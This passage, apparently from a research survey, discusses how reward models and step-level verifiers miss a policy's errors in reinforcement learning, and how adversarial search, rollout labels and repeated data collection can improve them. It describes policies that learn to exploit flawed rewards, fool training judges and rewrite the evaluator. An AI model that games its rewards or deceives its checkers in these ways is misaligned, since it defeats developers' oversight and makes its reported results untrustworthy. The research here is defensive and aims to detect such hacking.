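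Some learned verifiers don't fail in this way. In the study with the fine-tuned verifier, a verifier that output only a verdict wasn't hacked. In the study where accuracy fell to 31%, the researchers avoided the problem by using the PRM only when none of the policy's attempts passed the answer check.

Checking the policy with a second judge gives limited protection, because hacks that fool one judge can also fool others. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the policy learned to present its hacks in ways that reduced the training judge's accuracy by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%.

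### Errors that do little harm or help

Some wrong rewards barely affect training. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tests that accepted some incorrect solutions. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the wrongly accepted solutions didn't become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently had no general way to produce incorrect programs that the tests would accept.

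Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why such cases arise. In the simplest version of their model, an answer's logit, which determines its probability, changes at the rate

π(y) × ( r(y) − V ),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score. If a wrong answer's score is too high but still below V, the answer usually loses ground anyway. A wrong score also has little effect if the answer is very improbable. However, the longer training lasts, the more improbable the answer has to be, and the requirement tightens exponentially. The result is therefore compatible with the slow growth of the 2% group in the earlier example.

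A reward model's error can even speed up training. Suppose the best answer scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and all others score −1. The policy writes the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, so the average reward V is −0.80. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, almost nine times the best answer's rate of 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre answer first, and then changes slowly because switching to the best answer adds only 0.2 to the reward. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy would move directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time.

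By the same reasoning, a missed error can slow training even if it scores lower than correct work, provided it is much more common at the start. If the answer scoring 0.8 is wrong rather than mediocre, for example, the policy can stall on it, a danger that the selection formula understates.

The theory assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. To test its practical value, Shang and colleagues modified the usual measure of ranking accuracy so that it excludes a misranking when the worse answers all score below the policy's average. They used 13 reward models to train four language models, with another reward model as the ground truth. The modified measure was usually better than standard accuracy at predicting which reward model would improve a policy most. Still, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a developer can't predict much about how training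 will go from which errors this rule treats as harmless.

### Staged and spontaneous hacks

A detector can also look for reward hacking itself. Developers can stage hacks by telling a model to cheat, much as they can insert errors, but staged hacks may differ from those a policy discovers during training. Wong and colleagues' probes provide some evidence on whether detectors transfer from staged hacks to discovered ones.

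Besides the coding problems, two other tasks also had flawed rewards. One gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and the other gave too much weight to the number of facts in a biography. The policy learned to exploit all three flaws without being told to. The table compares probes trained on related data from elsewhere with probes trained on hacks from earlier runs of the same task. It gives each probe's AUC on responses to the task.

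| Task | Outside training data | AUC: outside data | AUC: hacks from earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Examples of deception | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Medical questions | Responses from a model told to flatter the user | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Labeled hallucinations | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The medical probe comes closest to a test of staged hacks. With its threshold set to flag about 10% of acceptable responses, it caught only 18% of the hacks. But its training data differed from the test data in both subject and how the behavior arose, so staging may not be the main cause of the low catch rate. The probes in the last column also had an advantage because their training and test examples came from the same three runs.

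The gap can widen once the policy starts training. Wong and colleagues report that the biography probe's recall was 68% before this training but about 30% on the hacks that emerged as the policy learned to exploit the reward.

In a more encouraging study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in a model's activations that represents taking a shortcut. Scores along this direction tracked the hacking that later emerged in training. When the researchers gave less credit to high-scoring answers, the share of hacks by Phi-4-mini fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of coding problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The sentence pairs transferred well enough to be useful, at least for this model and for one exploit, rewriting the evaluator.

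### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far trains a reward model on synthetic errors, optimizes a policy against it, and counts the errors it misses before and after. Gupta and Joshi write that no one has directly measured exploitable false positives on a policy's outputs as they change during reinforcement learning. Egashira and colleagues did count false positives throughout training, but they wrote the checker's mistakes by hand instead of using a detector that had learned its own. Tiwari and colleagues tested learned PRMs on synthetic errors, but didn't establish that the PRMs had been trained on any. Outside reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, which suggests how much a detector's recall could change as a policy improves.

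Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task would suit a direct test, because a program can check every answer. Researchers could train one detector on injected errors and another on the policy's natural errors, then set their thresholds so that both reject the same share of correct answers. They would optimize a copy of the policy against each detector and regularly record how common each type of error was and how often the detector accepted it. If the selection formula predicted the changes in how common each error was from the initial acceptance rates, a developer could spot dangerous errors before training. If it didn't, researchers could tell from the records whether the policy had found new errors or new ways of presenting the old ones.

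## Training detectors on errors closer to the policy's own

The simplest way to make a detector better at catching a policy's errors is to train it on some of them. Someone has to label those errors, and they become less typical of the policy as training changes it. Developers can label one batch of outputs, collect and label new batches during training, or train a generator to find errors the detector misses. Repeated collection keeps the detector's training data most similar to the policy's current errors. A single batch is similar to them only at first, and a generator may produce errors unlike the policy's.

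### Human judgments of each step

PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2023, contains 800,000 human judgments of single steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. Using a PRM trained on these labels, the researchers solved 78% of a sample of test problems. Recchia and colleagues describe this result as substantially better than that of supervising outcomes alone. The OpenAI team also found that the labels were more effective with active learning, in which developers choose the most informative examples to label.

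The errors in PRM800K are natural, but they came from GPT-4, so they are not on-policy for other models. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a PRM trained on PRM800K with one trained on automatically labeled solutions by open models. The second was better at choosing among a Llama 2 model's solutions to MATH problems. The researchers attribute this partly to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and Llama's. But their dataset was also four times as large as PRM800K, so the comparison doesn't show how much the source of the errors mattered.

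### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd replaces human judgments with rollout labels:

1. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each write 15 solutions to every training problem.
2. Another model, the completer, continues each solution eight times from every step.
3. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer. A soft label records the share that do.

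This produced labels for about 440,000 solutions without human labeling, but labeling a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. When Wang and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B policy using rewards from a PRM trained on the hard labels, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using an outcome reward model instead raised accuracy to only 81.8% and 31.3%.

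Rollouts label some wrong steps as correct and some correct steps as wrong. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer in 10% of its continuations from a certain wrong step, and in 20% from a correct but difficult step. The table shows how often hard labels would be wrong.

| Continuations per step | Wrong step labeled correct | Correct step labeled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 41% |
| 8 | 57% | 17% |
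| 32 | 97% | 0.1% |

Sampling more continuations makes it less likely that a difficult correct step is labeled wrong, but more likely that a wrong step is labeled correct. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 grade-school steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgments as continuations were added, but PRMs trained on them did no better than those trained on hard labels.

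*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows theoretically that a "correct" label is least reliable when few continuations succeeded. In the example above, if both kinds of step are equally common, a step with one success in eight is wrong 53% of the time, and a step with four is wrong 9% of the time. Dropping the doubtful steps would also remove many difficult but correct steps that a detector needs to learn.

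Newer policies add to the problem because they often correct themselves. If a step contains 12 × 8 = 98 and the continuation corrects this to 96 before reaching the right answer, the wrong step gets credit. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that rollout labels were only 61% to 67% accurate when compared with PRM800K's human labels, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. To reduce these labeling errors, they first use a language model to read each successful continuation and discount it if it explicitly corrected the step. They then train a PRM, replace the labels that differ greatly from its scores with those scores, and train again.

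| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing one of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After also revising labels | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The judge's task in the first stage is fairly easy, because an admitted correction is easier to spot than an unacknowledged error. But this stage doesn't help when the policy corrects itself silently. The risk in the second stage is that the PRM confidently scores a wrong step as correct and overwrites a correct label, so the labels it corrupts will tend to belong to errors it already misses. The higher F1 suggests that it corrected more labels than it corrupted.

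The improvement in choosing answers is less impressive given that picking the most common of the eight answers, without any PRM, was right 75.8% of the time. The final PRM also scored 16 points lower on ProcessBench than the Qwen PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained with filtered labels, though the Qwen PRM had about 12 times as much training data.

### Collecting errors again as the policy changes

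Even accurate labels describe only the policy that wrote the labeled outputs. Wang and colleagues used PRMs to choose among 256 answers from their Mistral policy, before and after reinforcement learning, and compared this method with choosing the most common answer.

| Policy | Grade school: most common answer | Grade school: PRM | MATH: most common answer | MATH: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 87.1% | 35.1% | 37.3% |
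| After reinforcement learning | 87.4% | 88.4% | 42.3% | 41.1% |

The PRM's advantage shrank on grade-school problems and became a disadvantage on MATH. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM wasn't good enough for the stronger policy, and suggest repeating the process. The result doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit the PRM, because a better policy also makes fewer easy errors.

Robotics researchers met a similar problem when they trained models to imitate an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the example of a model learning to steer a car. The model's training data cover the situations an expert driver gets into. After one mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never goes, where the model is more likely to make another. A model that errs with probability ε in the expert's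 situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train the model to copy the expert.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert say what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat.

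A detector has a version of this problem because its scores change the policy, which changes the outputs it has to judge. Ross and colleagues don't discuss detectors, but their argument uses a general inequality that also applies here. Let h_i be the detector in round i, and let ℓ_i(h) be detector h's average loss on the outputs of the policy trained against h_i. A learning method with average regret γ after N rounds guarantees

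(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(h_i) ≤ min_h (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(h) + γ.

The left side is the average loss of the detectors, each measured on the policy trained against it. The first term on the right is the lowest average loss any single detector could achieve over all rounds. If that term is small and γ shrinks toward zero, at least one round must produce a detector that has low loss on the policy trained against it. Training a detector once on the first policy's outputs does not guarantee this.

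The guarantee is weaker in practice because it requires correct labels in every round, and the usual way of shrinking γ assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. A detector with a low average loss can also miss a rare error that the policy is about to exploit. Every round requires a new set of labels, a new detector and more policy training. OpenAI's tampering procedure included a less demanding version of this, in which the team twice replaced the critic that contractors had to fool.

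### APRM

A generator can search for missed errors before the policy finds them. But an output that a detector accepts may simply be correct, so the search needs some other way to tell that it is wrong. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use reference solutions for this. In their method, APRM, a generator and a PRM, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, train against each other:

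1. The generator rewrites a correct step from a reference solution to a MATH problem.
2. A rule-based program compares the new step with the original and decides whether it is wrong.
3. The PRM judges the new step, earning +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.
4. The generator earns +1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct.

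The two models take turns training. Half of the PRM's examples are unaltered steps, and the rest come from current and earlier generators. Including the earlier generators' errors keeps the PRM from forgetting errors it has learned to catch.

The checking program simplifies formulas, compares numerical values and looks for problems such as division by zero, inconsistent units or a theorem used where its conditions don't hold. It also requires the new step to change no more than about a third of the original text, because a step can differ from the reference and still be right. In the pens problem, for example, a solver could start with 12 − 3 = 9 boxes instead of 12 × 8 = 96 pens. The limit excludes many valid alternatives like this, but it also excludes natural errors that change the whole approach.

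Juneja and colleagues used PRMs to guide four language models through five sets of math problems. They report that APRM raised accuracy over the best other PRM by 3.4 points on average, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, whose problems differ from those in training. The scores they list imply smaller gains of 2.3 points on average and 3.1 on JEEBench. APRM scored slightly below the other PRM on MATH, which supplied its training problems, and 5.2 points above it on OlympiadBench. Training APRM took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for the other PRM.

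Some evidence also suggests that APRM catches natural errors. Its judgments matched human labels on part of PRM800K better than those of the PRMs it was compared with. As a training reward for Gemma 3 12B, it raised accuracy on MATH from 76.8% to 86.8%, while a reward for correct final answers raised it to 80.0%. So a policy can improve when it trains against a detector that learned from synthetic errors. The final accuracy doesn't show how many flawed steps APRM accepted during training, or whether a longer run would have gone wrong.

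### Adv-RM

Most chat responses have no reference solution to compare with. The method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, called Adv-RM, uses a second reward model instead. A generator trains by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. Its reward for response y to prompt x is

r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y),

where r₁ is the target's score and r₂ the second model's. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high one from the target. The generator gets this reward only if the target scores the response above the average for an ordinary policy's responses, and a much lower reward otherwise.

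The researchers kept the responses with unusually large disagreement and paired each with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average. They labeled the ordinary response as better, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working.

The labels therefore depend on the second model being right. In a simulation with a known "gold" reward, disagreement between the two models was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with it for the generator's responses (−0.70). This makes disagreement a reasonable sign of a bad response in the extreme cases the generator searches for. However, the researchers acknowledge that the method can't find blind spots that both reward models share.

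With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was less overoptimization. The method took about 670 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the generator's responses were too similar to one another.

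### REFORM

REFORM, the method in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, infers a response's label from which of two policies wrote it. One policy learns from ordinary human preferences and the other from the same preferences reversed. REFORM treats every response from the first as good and every response from the second as bad.

To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM builds a response one token at a time. It takes the tokens that the reversed policy considers most likely and picks the one that maximizes

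r + α log π,

where r is the reward model's score for the text so far, π is the token's probability and α controls how much fluency counts. A similar search looks for good responses with low scores. The researchers start from the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, keep the new responses that it ranks wrongly, and train again with these corrections.

The resulting reward model usually lost less accuracy than the original when the researchers lengthened responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but it did slightly worse when they capitalized harmful words. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a drop of three and nine pairs out of 512. Policies trained with the new reward model were about as good as before or slightly better, according to Gemini's ratings of harmfulness.

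The search clearly beat simpler methods at finding good responses with low scores. Random edits and prompted rewrites also worked for finding bad responses with high scores, which are the errors a policy could exploit. The labels are assumptions and can be wrong, since a policy trained on reversed preferences can still write a good answer. The researchers used the responses without human labels to save money, but suggest having people label them in practice.

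### Would a policy find the same errors?

Errors found by search would be most useful if they resembled the errors a policy makes during training. The Adv-RM study provides a rough comparison of the two. In addition to the generator, the researchers trained a policy against each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table shows how often human judges agreed that a response had fooled the reward model, based on about 50 responses for each method.

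| Reward model | Generator's responses | Overoptimized policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | 79% | 18% |

The overoptimized policies' errors also looked different from the generator's. The policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The generator produced responses that just repeated the prompt, which the Skywork model rewarded; long texts with gibberish in the middle, which Llama-Nemotron accepted; and text without punctuation, which the largest model scored highly. These weaknesses mostly didn't carry over from one reward model to another, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each new detector.

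Training on these extreme responses still made policy training more stable. The extra pairs may have made the reward model more cautious about unfamiliar text in general, in which case the errors didn't need to match the policy's own. This gives more reason to expect help with obvious failures, such as gibberish, than with plausible reasoning mistakes.

APRM's generator learned to make more plausible mistakes. In one problem about a die whose numbers change after the first roll, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule, and finally it calculated both possible outcomes correctly but averaged them without weighting them by their probabilities. A solver could easily make that last mistake. However, the generator rarely produced errors in the conditions of theorems, and the PRM kept accepting solutions that applied a theorem where it didn't hold. Misapplying theorems in this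 way was the most common type of error that Yoshida and colleagues found in Llama's wrong answers.

Another option is to train a copy of the policy against the detector for too long, then label its outputs. These outputs would show what the policy learns to exploit, at least in that run, but someone would have to recognize the errors in them.

### Labeling requires a judge that can see the error

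All of these methods need a person or program to recognize natural errors in order to label them, but the errors a detector most needs to learn are those that available judges miss. If a judge marks an error as correct, the detector learns to accept it, and collecting more data from the policy only repeats the labeling mistake.

Some tasks have a judge that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error.

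| Task | Judge | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems with known answers | Reference answer | Faulty steps that lead to the right answer |
| Programs | Tests | Bugs that no test triggers |
| Formal proofs | Proof checker | A formal statement that doesn't match the intended one |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | The documents, read by a person or model | Misreadings that the reader shares, and relevant documents that the search didn't find |
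| Actions by an AI agent | Whether the task eventually succeeds | Bad actions that happen to work out |

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that uses formal verification tools instead of people to label the steps a detector is trained on. The paper's own method uses no detector and checks each operation against its declared input and output types. These checks can't be wrong in the way a learned PRM can, but they cover only what the declaration specifies.

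Outside formal reasoning, the judge can usually check only part of what makes an answer correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that most PRM research deals with steps that logic can verify. When a model answers from retrieved documents, those documents must also support each step. For advice, long reports or research plans, expert opinion is often the only check available, and experts can all miss the same errors. Sometimes a label becomes available later, as when users report a bug that reviewers overlooked, but that may be too late for training.

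Developers could train a detector in subjects where a good judge exists and use it in others. APRM, trained only on math, beat the other PRM on college science problems by 1.2 to 1.7 points with all four language models. With the smallest model, though, a prompting method without a trained PRM scored 47.6%, higher than both APRM (43.2%) and the other PRM. Recchia and colleagues suggest using their expert-checked flaws in fields such as medicine to test whether detectors trained on PRM800K or synthetic data work in other subjects. Such a test can reveal poor transfer, but building it requires the same scarce experts.

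### A practical protocol

For tasks with a usable judge, a developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Train the detector on many kinds of synthetic error, made by several generators. Add harmless edits to some of the correct answers so that traces of editing don't give away the label.
2. Sample outputs from the current policy without balancing right and wrong ones, and have the best available judge label them. Divide them by problem into sets for tuning, validation and testing.
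3. Tune the detector on the first natural set, then use the validation set to choose the version and threshold.
4. Search for outputs that fool the detector, have the judge check them, and add a limited number to the training data.
5. Train the policy for a limited time, then draw a new test set from its outputs. Label a random sample and, separately, a sample of the highest-scoring outputs.
6. If the detector has got worse, add newly labeled errors to the old training data, retrain it and draw another test set before continuing.

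The first three steps follow the two-phase training that worked for bug detectors. A small natural set can be quite useful when supplemented with data that are easier to label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trained a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K plus solutions labeled only by their final answers. In the ProcessBench comparison described earlier, this PRM found errors better than one trained on the step labels alone. The summarization experiments showed that held-out synthetic errors are a poor guide for step 3.

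The test sets need to be large enough to show a change in recall. If a detector catches 80 of 100 natural errors, the margin of error on its recall is about 8 points either way, and halving that margin requires 400 errors. Finding 100 errors means labeling about 500 outputs if one in five is flawed, or 2,000 if one in 20 is. OpenAI's contractors needed 50 minutes for each critique, and at that rate 500 outputs would take more than 400 hours.

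The sample of high-scoring outputs can be smaller, since it is meant to show whether the policy is earning reward for errors. If 5% of those outputs are flawed, a random sample of 60 will include at least one flawed output about 95% of the time. A judge that misses the same errors as the detector would find none, so it is worth having someone other than the usual labeler review this sample.

Keeping the old test sets helps explain a drop in performance. If recall falls on new outputs but not on old ones, the policy is probably making errors the detector never learned to catch. If it falls on both, retraining has damaged the detector, and training on more of the earlier data may fix it.

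When a reliable check exists, keeping it as the main reward and using the detector only as a supplement is safer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on PRMs as the primary reward because policies can exploit systematic flaws in them. Without a reliable check, steps 2 and 5 can measure only whether the detector agrees with the available judges. A developer can still use the detector to filter training data or flag outputs for review, which gives the policy less opportunity to learn what the detector misses than using it as a reward would.
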